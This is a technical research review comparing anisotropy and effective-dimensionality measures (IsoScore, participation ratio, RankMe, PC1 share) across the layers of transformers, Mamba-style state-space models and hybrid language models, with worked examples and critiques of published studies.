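because $\sum_i \lambda_i / \lVert\lambda\rVert$ is the square root of the participation ratio. Dividing by 2 gives $\delta^2 (d - \sqrt{d}) = d - \sqrt{d \cdot \text{PR}}$. Putting this into the formula for $\phi$ leaves $\phi = \text{PR}/d$, and therefore

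$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{PR} - 1}{d - 1}.$$

The published examples agree with the formula. Rudman and colleagues report that two-dimensional Gaussians with variance ratios of 1, 3 and 75 use 1.9996, 1.6105 and 1.0281 dimensions. The participation ratio gives 2, 1.6 and 1.027, and small differences like these are expected when estimating from sampled points. Rudman and Eickhoff use a harder case in 768 dimensions, with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 followed by 764 ones. They report 0.86, and the formula gives 0.867 for the true covariance and 0.865 for the 250,000 points they drew.

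IsoScore and the participation ratio therefore aren't independent evidence. When the width $d$ is large, IsoScore is roughly the participation ratio divided by $d$, and converting it back to a participation ratio is often more informative. The scores of 0.004 and 0.007 for the fine-tuned BERT-type models look nearly the same, but with 768-dimensional activations they correspond to about four and six dimensions.

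Rudman and Eickhoff's variant, IsoScore*, changes only the covariance matrix. They wanted a score that they could compute on each small batch during training, where a covariance estimated from the batch alone is poor. They therefore mix the batch covariance $\Sigma_X$ with a covariance $\Sigma_S$ from a much larger reference sample:

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1 - \zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S.$$

The remaining steps are the same, so IsoScore* is the rescaled participation ratio of $\Sigma_\zeta$, and setting $\zeta = 0$ recovers the original IsoScore. IsoScore* depends on the reference sample as well as the batch. In one passage of the paper's text, $\zeta$ is attached to the batch covariance instead, so anyone reproducing the score should check the code for its meaning.

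### One spectrum, very different answers

Suppose a cloud of activations in 1,000 dimensions has one singular value of 30 and 999 singular values of 1. The variances are proportional to the squared singular values, which sum to $900 + 999 = 1{,}899$. The PC1 share is $900/1{,}899$, or 47%. The participation ratio is $1{,}899^2 / (900^2 + 999)$, about 4.4, and the IsoScore is $3.4/999$, about 0.003. The effective rank uses the unsquared singular values, which sum to 1,029, so the large direction has a weight of only $30/1{,}029$, about 3%. The entropy of the weights is $\ln 1{,}029 - 0.029 \times \ln 30 \approx 6.84$, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 932.

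If a cloud of activations has a standard deviation of 30 in one of its 1,000 dimensions and 1 in each of the others, its participation ratio is below five, while its effective rank is about 930. Both results are correct, but the two measures weight the large dimension differently. The effective rank uses standard deviations, so that dimension contributes only 30 to a total of 1,029. The participation ratio squares the variances, so the same dimension contributes 810,000 to the sum of squares, and the other 999 together contribute 999. Taking the entropy of the variances, as Del Giudice does, gives 76 dimensions.

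In the table, the largest singular value varies and the other 999 stay at 1. If the cloud is symmetric about the origin, the mean cosine is 0 in every row.

| Largest singular value | PC1 share | Participation ratio | IsoScore | Entropy count on variances | Effective rank (RankMe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 110 | 0.11 | 723 | 986 |
| 30 | 47% | 4.4 | 0.003 | 76 | 932 |
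| 100 | 91% | 1.2 | 0.0002 | 2.5 | 723 |

RankMe can be high even when one direction dominates. It is still 723 when 91% of the variance lies along one line. However, RankMe also reflects how the remaining variance is spread, which PC1 share, the participation ratio and IsoScore miss. If the top singular value stays at 30 but the remaining variance is concentrated in 100 directions instead of 999, PC1 share stays at 47% and the participation ratio barely changes, from 4.45 to 4.40, but RankMe drops from 932 to 90. The entropy-based count computed on variances also falls, from 76 to 22.5. PC1 share and IsoScore mostly describe the top of the spectrum, while RankMe mostly describes the length of its tail.

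If a paper reports only "effective dimensionality", readers can't tell which of these it measured. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report RankMe, IsoScore and PC1 share together, which covers both ends of the spectrum. But IsoScore adds little to PC1 share once one direction dominates. For a PC1 share of $s$, the participation ratio must lie between $1/s$ and $1/s^2$, so a share of 50% limits it to between 2 and 4, whatever the model's width. Readers can use this to check published numbers quickly. For example, a model of width 2,048 with a PC1 share of 50% can't have an IsoScore above 0.0015.

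### Whether to subtract the mean

Failing to subtract the mean distorts the other measures. For the isotropic cloud in 768 dimensions, whose mean has length 100, the average squared size without subtraction is $100^2 + 1 = 10{,}001$ along the direction of the mean and 1 along each of the other 767 directions, so the mean looks like a very large principal component.

| Measure | Mean subtracted | Mean left in |
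|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 | 0.93 |
| PC1 share | 0.13% | 93% |
| Participation ratio | 768 | 1.16 |
| IsoScore formula | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Effective rank | 768 | 510 |

Rudman and colleagues define IsoScore using the covariance matrix, so the mean does not affect it. PC1 share is a fraction of variance, so it requires subtracting the mean. Standard PCA software does this automatically, but a bare singular value decomposition does not. Shang and colleagues do not subtract the mean when computing energy shares for Mamba-2's recurrent state, so a constant offset can account for much of those shares.

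Ben-Artzy and Schwartz may have computed RankMe without centring the activations. The formula from Garrido and colleagues uses the singular values of the embedding matrix without subtracting a mean, and the definition in Hoang and colleagues has the same form. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also define RankMe on the activation matrix and don't mention centring. If they left the mean in, a model with a long mean vector would get a lower RankMe than it would with centring, and part of any gap between a transformer and a state-space model could come from the means. Their PC1 shares and IsoScores also show the transformers as less evenly spread, so a lack of centring is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

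Some analyses also standardise the activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Del Giudice notes that this replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix, which can give a different count. In the 1,000-dimensional example, suppose the dominant direction lies along a single coordinate. Standardising shrinks that coordinate to match the others, and the participation ratio rises from 4.4 to 1,000. If the dominant direction is instead spread equally over all 1,000 coordinates, every coordinate has the same standard deviation, and the participation ratio stays at 4.4. Because the standardised result depends on which way the dominant direction points, it is poorly suited to comparing two models whose coordinates have no common meaning.

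### How many tokens are enough

A cloud of $N$ centred points has at most $N - 1$ directions with any variance, so a small sample must look flatter than the distribution it came from. The error remains well after $N$ passes $d$. For independent points from a Gaussian distribution with participation ratio PR, the ratio measured on $N$ points, $\text{PR}_N$, follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_N} \approx \frac{1}{\text{PR}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

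When the number of points $N$ equals the dimension $d$, a perfectly isotropic cloud appears to use only half its dimensions. In Rudman and Eickhoff's 768-dimensional example, the approximation gives an IsoScore of about 0.44 for a batch of 700 points, roughly half the true value. Mixing in the covariance of a 75,000-point reference sample removed most of the error.

This error is much larger for even clouds than for lopsided ones. If one model has a true participation ratio of 1,000 and another has 10, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives estimates of about 500 and 9.9. Too little data therefore makes the gap between the models look smaller than it is.

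The effective rank has a smaller sampling error, but dividing by $\min(N, d)$, as Hoang and colleagues do, doesn't remove that error, because an isotropic cloud can still score below 1. The table shows the scores for independent Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. Without sampling error, every row would be 1.

| Tokens per dimension, $N/d$ | Participation ratio divided by $d$ | Effective rank divided by $\min(N, d)$ |
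|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For isotropic noise, the normalised effective rank is furthest from 1 when $N$ equals $d$, and Hoang and colleagues measure close to that point. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, it would be about 0.81 for a model of width 2,048, 0.87 for a width of 2,560 and 0.93 for 4,096. The highest average they report for any model is 0.837, for a hybrid with partly randomised weights. This dependence on width doesn't affect comparisons between models of equal width, such as Mamba-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B, but it does affect averages over families of mixed width to some extent. Real activations are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the table can't supply an exact correction.

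Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use half a million tokens in 2,048 dimensions, or about 244 per dimension. That would be far more than enough if the tokens were independent, since Garrido and colleagues found 25,600 samples, or 12.5 per dimension, enough for 2,048-dimensional embeddings. But tokens from the same document resemble each other, so they count as fewer independent points. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's sample has only 1,500 documents, so the variance between documents can span at most 1,499 directions.

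Mean cosine similarity needs less data. Rudman and colleagues sampled 250,000 pairs and found less similarity than earlier studies, some of which, including Ethayarajh's, used as few as 1,000. They attributed the difference to sampling noise, but noise can't explain a large disagreement. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error of the mean over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Differences in the text or in the choice of words are more likely causes.

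Repeating a measurement on several random subsets shows how much the result varies between samples, but it doesn't reveal the bias from using too few tokens, which affects every subset alike. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's five subsets gave nearly the same values, but five subsets of 1,000 tokens from an isotropic 1,000-dimensional cloud would also agree closely, all giving a participation ratio near 500 instead of 1,000. A better test is to double the number of tokens and see whether the measured value rises.

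The five seeds in that study also select different text for the same trained models, so they don't show how much RankMe would change if someone retrained Pythia-1.4B from another random start. A claim about architectures needs to account for that variation.

### What a single number leaves out

The PC1 share, participation ratio, IsoScore and effective rank don't identify the directions in which activations vary most. All four depend only on the spectrum, which stays the same when the cloud of activations is rotated. Two layers can both have a PC1 share of 47% while their dominant directions are at right angles. The dominant direction might separate punctuation from words in one model and come from a few tokens with extremely large activations in another.

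The number of effective dimensions also doesn't determine the shape of the data. Del Giudice describes an ellipsoid that has exactly two effective dimensions by the entropy measure but is not a flat disc, because it varies in all three directions, more in one than in the other two. He also distinguishes effective dimensionality from intrinsic dimensionality, the number of variables needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. Points spaced evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimensionality of 1, since an angle locates each of them, but a participation ratio of 2.

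A higher score is also not necessarily better. Among image models trained by the same method, Garrido and colleagues found that those with higher effective rank generally classified better, although a high rank didn't guarantee good classification, and they advise against using rank to compare different methods. Rudman and Eickhoff found the opposite for IsoScore* when they fine-tuned their three language models on nine tasks. Lowering isotropy improved most task scores, by at most about 1.2 points, though DistilBERT lost 1.2 points on one question-answering task. These findings may not conflict, since they concern different models and training stages, and the two measures respond to different parts of the spectrum.

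A plot of the full spectrum on a logarithmic scale shows both the dominant direction and the tail, and can be drawn directly from the singular values. Finding out what the dominant direction represents also requires saving the PC1 vector and listing the tokens whose activations lie furthest along it.

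## How spread changes with depth in each architecture

In Mamba models, the spread of the residual stream peaks at an intermediate layer and shrinks sharply by the output. In most transformers that researchers have measured, the spread at the output is close to its maximum. Two studies support this, although their abstracts might seem to disagree.

### Spread over pooled text

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz computed RankMe, IsoScore and PC1 share at every layer of Pythia-1.4B, Mamba-1.4B, Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B. Each SSM had a higher RankMe than the transformer of the same size at all but the final layers. The transformers had much lower IsoScores and higher PC1 shares, regardless of size.

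An appendix adds two more transformer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2. RankMe grew with model size, as expected of a count when larger models have wider activations, but SSMs still had a higher RankMe than transformers of similar scale. IsoScore and PC1 share barely changed with size. For the transformers, the steady PC1 share is evidence that the dominant direction isn't peculiar to one model size. The steady IsoScore is weaker evidence, because a dominant PC1 holds it close to zero at any of these widths. The paper also cites earlier work that found Pythia less anisotropic than other transformers, so the Pythia pair probably understates the contrast between SSMs and transformers.

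Ben-Artzy and Schwartz call the SSM activations "highly isotropic", but they show the values only as curves and describe them relative to the transformers. The safer reading is that Mamba's activations are much less anisotropic than a transformer's. High isotropy in absolute terms is hard to reach. At a width of 2,048, an IsoScore of 0.5 requires a participation ratio above 1,000, which is impossible if PC1 holds more than about 3% of the variance. A model whose first component held 10% would spread its variance far more evenly than a transformer whose first component held 50%, yet its IsoScore would be below 0.05.

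### Spread within one text

Hoang and colleagues measured normalised effective rank across the layers of six transformers, nine models that they class as SSMs, and six hybrids. They summarise each model by its peak rank and its retention, which is the rank at the output as a percentage of the peak, and average both over seven datasets.

Pythia-1.4B retains 93.3% of its peak spread of 0.470, while Mamba-1.4B retains 35.4% of its higher peak of 0.558. The pattern is similar in the larger models, with Pythia-2.8B retaining 91.4% and Mamba-2.8B 30.1%.

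These peaks also give a rough estimate of how far each model is from isotropic. At this width and input length, even isotropic noise would reach only about 0.81 because of sampling error. At their peak layers, Mamba-1.4B reaches 69% of that value and Pythia-1.4B reaches 58%, so both are well short of isotropic and the gap between them is modest. A single dominant direction barely changes effective rank, though, so this comparison mostly describes the rest of the spectrum.

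How much of its peak spread a model retains depends heavily on the text, so a single retention figure averages over very different results. All three families retained least on KVPR, a retrieval task in which the input is a table of randomly generated identifiers. Transformers kept 61.8% of their peak on KVPR, compared with 88% to 94% on the other six datasets. The SSMs kept 24.1%, compared with 56% to 67%. Mamba2-2.7B retained 10.0% on KVPR and 50.2% on MDQA, whose prompts pair a question with several documents.

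### Why the two abstracts seem to disagree

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report that SSMs spread variance much more uniformly than transformers. Hoang and colleagues report that transformers keep most of their token diversity at the output while SSMs compress it. The first abstract describes the whole network and the second emphasizes the last layer. But both studies find that Mamba has a higher effective rank than transformers in the middle layers and a lower one at the end.

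The measures also respond to different parts of the spectrum, PC1 share and IsoScore to the top and effective rank mostly to the tail. Suppose one model of width 2,000 spreads its variance equally over only 400 directions. Its RankMe is 400 and its PC1 share is 0.25%. A second model of the same width has half its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over the other 1,999. Its RankMe is about 1,880 and its PC1 share is 50%. The first model is narrower by RankMe, but the second is narrower by PC1 share. Mamba's last layers may resemble the first model and a transformer's the second, since Ben-Artzy and Schwartz make an exception of the final layers only for RankMe.

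Hoang and colleagues show that effective rank computed from singular values and effective rank computed from their squares can move in opposite directions from one layer to the next. In their example, ten singular values change from 10, 2 and eight of 0.1 to 12, 2 and eight of 0.2. The effective rank computed from the singular values rises from 2.19 to 2.49, because the eight smallest values now make up a larger share of the total. With squared singular values, it falls from 1.19 to 1.15, because the leading direction's share of the total has grown.

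Some of the apparent conflict also comes from an earlier version of the same paper, from January 2026, which tested four models on two retrieval tasks and measured cosine similarity between tokens. It concluded that transformers make tokens alike in early layers and then separate them again, while SSMs keep tokens distinct early and make them alike in late layers. It attributed these opposite paths to "fundamental architectural properties rather than training artifacts", and supported this with a theorem that a transformer layer changes its input more, on average, than a Mamba block does. The main proof covers a single layer, and an appendix extends it to deeper networks. The main proof assumes random Gaussian inputs that are independent across tokens. It also replaces the nonlinear activation functions with linear ones, which removes much of what distinguishes a trained network.

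The current version covers 21 models, adds effective rank and reports that the profiles depend on pretrained weights, nearly the reverse of the earlier attribution. The cosine pattern looks weaker in the larger set. At the output, cosine similarity averages 79.1% of its peak across layers for transformers and 87.1% for SSMs. The gap is small, and Mamba2-2.7B (73.2%) falls below the transformer Llama-3.1-8B (86.9%).

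Cosine similarity and effective rank can also give conflicting pictures of spread within one model. On news texts from the AG News dataset, the effective rank of Mamba2-1.3B fell from 0.423 at layer 19 to 0.170 at the output, while its cosine similarity fell only from 0.947 to 0.911. The cosines are high partly because Hoang and colleagues average the activations at each position over all inputs before comparing positions, which cancels much of what differs between texts.

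### Differences within each family

The SSMs' mean peak is only 0.017 above the transformers', but individual peaks range from 0.371 to 0.606 among SSMs and from 0.329 to 0.576 among transformers. With six models in one group and nine in the other, a gap that small doesn't support a general claim that SSMs have richer middle layers. The difference is much clearer between matched models, such as Mamba-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B.

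The table gives each model's peak and output rank on GovReport, a dataset of long government reports, and the model's average retention across all seven datasets.

| Model | Class | Peak | Output | Retention, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Transformer | 0.341 | 0.341 | 96.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Transformer | 0.482 | 0.477 | 93.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.548 | 0.528 | 91.4% |
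| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Transformer | 0.392 | 0.378 | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 0.589 | 0.559 | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Transformer | 0.575 | 0.378 | 63.2% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | SSM | 0.506 | 0.506 | 93.1% |
| Gated-DeltaNet-1.3B | SSM | 0.451 | 0.451 | 92.2% |
| Mamba-3 MIMO-1.5B | SSM | 0.592 | 0.390 | 63.7% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | SSM | 0.502 | 0.342 | 62.8% |
| Mamba-3 SISO-1.5B | SSM | 0.390 | 0.182 | 48.4% |
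| Mamba2-2.7B | SSM | 0.504 | 0.195 | 36.0% |
| Mamba-1.4B | SSM | 0.573 | 0.223 | 35.4% |
| Mamba2-1.3B | SSM | 0.513 | 0.188 | 35.3% |
| Mamba-2.8B | SSM | 0.630 | 0.199 | 30.1% |

Retention varies too widely among SSMs for the 55.2% average to describe a typical model. The four Mamba and Mamba-2 models retain between 30% and 36%, the two DeltaNet models retain more than 92%, and the other three fall between 48% and 64%. The late narrowing is well established for Mamba and Mamba-2, but it isn't a property of recurrent models in general.

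DeltaNet fits awkwardly in the SSM group because its developers presented it as a linear transformer, a model whose attention is simplified so that it can run as a recurrence. Like Mamba, it carries past text in a fixed-size state, but before storing a new value under a key, it removes the value already stored there. On every dataset except KVPR, its rank was highest at the output. It is unclear whether this writing rule is the cause, because DeltaNet differs from Mamba in other ways too.

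Among the transformers, Qwen2.5-32B is an exception, retaining 63.2% of its peak rank, about the same as RWKV-7. A model can also have high retention without a wide spread. GPT-Neo-1.3B has the highest retention of all because its rank never rises far, and on GovReport its output rank of 0.341 matches that of RWKV-7, which lost about a third of its peak.

Llama-3.1-8B peaks higher than seven of the nine SSMs on GovReport and all nine on AG News. Part of that lead probably comes from its width. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, which raises the ceiling for isotropic noise from 0.81 to about 0.93. Dividing each GovReport peak by its ceiling gives 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, the same as Mamba2-1.3B and less than Mamba-1.4B's 0.71. This correction is rough because real tokens aren't independent noise, but it is large enough to change the ranking. Retention avoids the problem because it compares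 two layers of the same width.

### Mamba-3 and the hybrids

Mamba-3, the newest generation in the table, has two versions, SISO and MIMO, named for whether the recurrence handles single or multiple inputs and outputs. Both have higher retention than the older Mamba models, but SISO's is higher only because its peak is so low. Its output rank on GovReport is 0.182, lower than Mamba-1.4B's 0.223. MIMO has an output rank of 0.390, although it still loses about a third of its peak. The two versions have the same nominal size, but MIMO's output rank is more than twice SISO's.

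The hybrids vary even more. The next table shows where each one uses attention, along with its rank and retention. Rank again comes from GovReport, and retention comes from all seven datasets.

| Hybrid | Attention | Peak | Output | Retention, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Every fourth block, between Gated DeltaNet blocks | 0.513 | 0.459 | 82.9% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 4 of 52 stages | 0.509 | 0.383 | 73.8% |
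| Zamba2-1.2B | One shared block, used at 6 of 38 stages | 0.543 | 0.414 | 70.4% |
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 8 of 26 layers, limited to 2,048 tokens | 0.484 | 0.355 | 65.3% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | 6 of 64 blocks | 0.571 | 0.170 | 28.9% |
| Falcon-H1-1.5B | All 24 blocks, in parallel with Mamba | 0.498 | 0.083 | 15.2% |

Having more attention blocks does not ensure that a model preserves spread at the output. Falcon-H1 has attention in every block but retains the least spread of all 21 models, while Nemotron-H has attention at only four of its 52 stages and retains 73.8%. The kind of recurrence may matter more. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet between its attention blocks, and the standalone Gated DeltaNet model retains 92.2%. Mamba2Attn has its last attention block at layer 57 and ends with Mamba-2 blocks, and its profile looks much like that of plain Mamba-2. But the six hybrids come from different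 developers and differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

### What could narrow the output

One possible cause is the mean, which Hoang and colleagues don't subtract, so the rank would fall if the tokens of a text drifted towards a common offset. They also report a quantity called sharpness, which can test this. For the $n$ activations $h_i$ of one text, with mean $\mu$, it is

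$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2(n-1)\sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert^2} = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert^2}.$$

The right-hand form shows that sharpness is almost exactly the share of the activations' total squared length that remains after subtracting the mean, so it can't be much above 1. On the five datasets without a retrieval task, Mamba-2.8B's sharpness at the output was between 16% and 34% of its highest value across layers. The mean must therefore account for at least about two-thirds of the squared length at the output.

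That is a large offset, but it explains only a little of the narrowing. If 2,000 directions of equal strength gain a mean that holds 84% of the total squared length, the minimum implied by the lowest of those sharpness figures, the effective rank falls by 16%, to about 1,680. Mamba-2.8B had that lowest sharpness on GovReport, where its effective rank fell by 68%. Most of the loss must therefore come from a shorter tail, meaning the activations vary along fewer directions around their mean. In Falcon-H1, by contrast, sharpness at the output is only about 1% of its highest value, so nearly all of the squared length is a shared offset. In the same calculation, an offset that size would cut the effective rank by more than half.

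The final normalisation could also reduce the rank, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause. Hoang and colleagues apply it only to the last recorded layer, whereas the exception that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz make for RankMe covers more than one final layer.

A third possibility is that the blocks gradually erase the differences between tokens. Hoang and colleagues constructed a Mamba-2 block that does this. Two tokens share one component and differ in another, the contrast $\xi = (\xi_1, \xi_2)$, which starts at $(1, -1)$. Each block updates the contrast by

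$$\xi \leftarrow \xi - \eta f(\xi),$$

where $f$ is the output of the complete block, with its recurrence, gate and normalisation, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Near zero, the update shrinks the contrast every time. Over many blocks the two tokens become identical and the effective rank approaches 1, although no single block changes much. This would fit the pattern in the Mamba models, which move steadily through their layers and still end up narrow. But the simulation ran 1,500 copies of the same block with weights chosen for the purpose, while Mamba-2.8B has 64 blocks with different weights. The construction establishes that a Mamba-2 block can lose diversity this way, and leaves open whether trained ones do.

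The fixed size of the recurrent state explains less of the Mamba models' loss of spread than it might seem to. Hoang and colleagues prove that whatever one Mamba-2 head passes from the tokens before a given point to the tokens after it has rank at most $N$, the size of the state. An attention head has no such limit. In Mamba2Attn, however, $N$ is 128 and each head is 64 numbers wide, so the limit does not restrict what a head can carry. Each token's own activation also bypasses the state through the residual stream. DeltaNet has a fixed-size state too, yet it keeps its spread to the end, and Mamba models with randomised weights finish with much more spread than trained ones. This suggests that the loss comes from something the Mamba models learn.

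## What produces the dominant direction

Attention is the obvious candidate for producing the dominant direction in transformers, because Mamba blocks lack attention. But transformers' feed-forward layers could also produce it, and training on text in which a few words are very common could concentrate variance in any architecture. A few tokens with extreme activations could produce the same statistics.

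### The hybrid test

In the hybrid model Jamba2, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that PC1 share rose and RankMe fell after each attention layer, and that the following Mamba layers gradually reversed both changes. They conclude that attention is probably "the primary driver of dimensional collapse".

They also write that IsoScore rises after attention, which doesn't fit their finding that transformers have lower IsoScores than SSMs. A move towards transformer-like geometry should lower the score. IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, which has to fall if PC1 grows while the other directions keep their relative sizes. PC1's share and IsoScore can both rise only if other large directions shrink. For example, suppose PC1 and PC2 each hold 30% of the variance and the rest is spread thinly. The participation ratio is about 5.6. If PC1 grows to 35% and all the other variance is spread thinly,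 the ratio rises to about 8.2. It would be odd for every attention layer to do this, so "increase" is probably a slip for "decrease". In the figure's caption, they claim only that attention blocks raise the dominance of PC1 and that this dominance declines over the Mamba layers.

The fall in PC1 share over the Mamba layers could be dilution, because each block adds to the residual stream and can lower the share without removing anything. Suppose an attention layer leaves a variance of 100 along one direction and 100 spread over all the others, so PC1 share is 50%. If each Mamba block then adds a variance of 20 in other directions, the share falls to 45%, 42% and 38% over three blocks, although the variance along the dominant direction is still 100. A researcher could tell dilution from removal by plotting the variance along PC1 and checking whether PC1 keeps pointing the same way from layer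 to layer.

The test also covers only one model and isn't a controlled experiment. A transformer block contains a feed-forward network as well as attention, and either could add the dominant direction. The layers trained together, so the Mamba layers may have learned to compensate for what attention adds, and might behave differently in a model without attention. Hoang and colleagues propose a more conclusive experiment, pretraining models of the same size on the same data and varying only the recurrence and the placement of attention.

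Their own results on hybrid models agree with those on Jamba2 about the dominant direction, but less clearly about effective rank. They compared the stages that contain attention with the purely recurrent stages in Zamba2 and Qwen3.5 on a retrieval task. The attention stages showed no detectable extra loss of effective rank ($p \ge 0.37$). When they computed effective rank from squared singular values, which gives the leading directions more weight, the attention stages lost significantly more ($p \le 0.003$). Each model has only six attention stages, so the test could easily miss a modest loss of effective rank.

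A growing dominant direction would produce exactly this pair of results. For a cloud with one singular value $x$ and $M$ others equal to 1, Hoang and colleagues derive how the entropy $\mathcal{H}_\beta$ behind each count responds to $x$:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{H}_\beta}{d\ln x} = -\beta^2 a_\beta (1 - a_\beta)\ln x, \qquad a_\beta = \frac{x^\beta}{x^\beta + M}.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary effective rank, and $\beta = 2$ gives the version computed from squares. With $M = 999$ and $x = 30$, the slope is about −0.1 for the ordinary version and −3.4 for the squared version. Increasing the top singular value by 10% lowers the ordinary effective rank from 932 to 923 and the squared version from 76 to 54. So if attention in Jamba2 lowers RankMe by more than a little, it must be shortening the tail of the spectrum as well as enlarging a single direction.

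### Whether attention makes it inevitable

In 2024, Godey, Clergerie and Sagot published *Anisotropy is inherent to self-attention in transformers*, and Machina and Mercer published *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers*. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite the first paper to support their reading of Jamba2. They cite the second for its finding that the Pythia models are less anisotropic than other transformers, but reply that Pythia is still significantly more anisotropic than the SSMs.

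That reply is compatible with both papers, depending on what "inherent" means. If it means that every model with attention must be strongly anisotropic, one family of nearly isotropic transformers refutes the claim. If it means that attention pushes activations towards anisotropy, and that other choices determine how far they go, then Pythia is just a mild case. The comparison with Mamba can support only this second, weaker claim. Pythia does show that attention alone doesn't determine the size of the effect.

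Attention isn't necessary for anisotropy as measured by angles, either, since Gao and colleagues and Ethayarajh also found it in models built on LSTMs. We can't tell from their angle measurements whether those models had a dominant principal component.

### A few extreme tokens or coordinates

Transformers often have a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest, which researchers call outlier or rogue dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), cited by Bernas and colleagues, found that these dimensions can obscure the quality of a model's representations. A related phenomenon is the massive activation, an extreme value that appears at only a few tokens.

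Outlier coordinates and massive activations affect PC1 share differently. An outlier coordinate that takes nearly the same large value for every token shifts the mean, so subtracting the mean removes its effect. It raises PC1 share only if its value varies between tokens. Massive activations vary between tokens by definition, since most tokens don't have one, so a few of them can create a dominant direction.

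A small number of tokens with massive activations could produce the dominant direction. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz pooled about 500,000 tokens from 1,500 texts, so about one token in every 333 is the first in its text. Suppose that first tokens all have the same massive activation, at a distance $D$ from the mean of the other tokens, and that the other tokens have a total variance $V$ around that mean. First tokens make up a fraction $p = 1/333$ of all tokens and add a variance of about $pD^2$ along one direction. This equals $V$ when $D$ is about 18 times $\sqrt{V}$, the typical distance of an ordinary token from the mean. First tokens, 0.3% of the total, would then account for half the variance. If $D$ were only six times $\sqrt{V}$, they would account for a tenth.

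Ben-Artzy and Schwartz don't report which tokens lie furthest along PC1, so their pooled results don't exclude this. Their principal-component plots of the middle layers of Pythia and Mamba give weak evidence against it. These plots use sentences that state a fact and include only the last token of the answer, which is seldom the first token in a sentence. Mamba's activations were still visibly more spread out than Pythia's. A stronger test would be to recompute PC1 share without the first token of each text, or without the most extreme 1% of tokens.

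Extreme tokens also occur in models without attention. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions a version of Mamba for images whose developers added extra tokens, called registers, to remove outliers. Even if massive activations explained the dominant direction in Pythia, we would still need to explain why Mamba trained on text doesn't develop a direction of the same size.

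### Frequent words and what they do to gradients

Bernas and colleagues explain anisotropy through learning rather than attention alone, starting with word frequency. They measured how far each word's embedding strayed from its average position across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent words tended to stray less (distance correlated with log frequency at about −0.5). In two EuroBERT models the correlation was weaker or absent, at −0.2 and 0.1.

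They then assume that the possible activations around a word lie on a smooth curved surface. Close to any point, the surface is nearly flat, so moving a small distance $t$ in a tangent direction (along the surface) produces a displacement of only about $t^2$ in the normal direction (off the flat plane). If $t$ is 0.1, that displacement is about 0.01. Because frequent words stay close to their centres, most of the variation during training is in tangent directions.

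The gradient for a linear layer is the sum over tokens of the output error signal times the input. Weights that read tangent directions therefore get updates of order $t$, and those that read normal directions get updates of order $t^2$. Training strengthens the tangent directions and later layers come to depend on them, which increases their share of the next gradients. Attention should amplify this effect because an attention score is a product of two projections of the activations. Tangent parts contribute terms of order $t^2$, mixed parts $t^3$ and normal parts $t^4$, and the softmax then exponentiates the differences.

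To test this, Bernas and colleagues fitted a small set of directions to activations from the first 30% of training in ten transformers. They compared the gradient energy per dimension along these directions with that along equally many perpendicular ones. In the early phase, the ratio was often 10 or more, and in EuroBERT-610m it was between 11 and 69, depending on the layer. It usually fell later, from 21 to 1.6 in that model's last layer. The $p$-values can't go below 0.048, because each compares the fitted directions with only 20 random alternatives.

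The large ratios are weaker evidence for the account than they appear. The gradient matrix is a sum of products of error signals and centred activations, so directions with more activation variance tend to receive more gradient even if the error signals are random. Bernas and colleagues chose their directions because they had high activation variance, so a large ratio was likely whether or not gradients build up the anisotropy. A ratio of 69 might still be larger than the variances alone would produce.

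The account also doesn't explain why Mamba should be different. Mamba-1.4B learned from the same text as Pythia-1.4B, with the same tokeniser, and uses many linear projections, so the steps about frequency and gradients apply to it equally. The step about products has a parallel too, since a Mamba block multiplies its output by a gate computed from the same input. Only the softmax is specific to attention, and Bernas and colleagues didn't test its contribution separately or include any SSM. Their theory also concerns several directions in the neighbourhood of a single word, while PC1 is one direction across all tokens.

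### What untrained weights do

To separate the effects of architecture from those of learning, Hoang and colleagues replaced the learned weights in all 21 of their models with random ones and measured normalised effective rank again. They used three standard recipes, which draw the random numbers at different scales. The table gives the output values, averaged over seven datasets.

| Family | Trained | Gaussian | Xavier | Kaiming |
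|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (6 models) | 0.416 | 0.233 | 0.073 | 0.100 |
| SSMs (9 models) | 0.274 | 0.705 | 0.654 | 0.663 |
| Hybrids (6 models) | 0.281 | 0.689 | 0.633 | 0.627 |

With random weights, the SSMs' mean output rank is 3.0 to 9.0 times the transformers'. Training raises the transformers' mean and cuts the SSMs' by more than half, leaving the SSMs with the lower mean. This drop produces the narrowing in Mamba's final layer.

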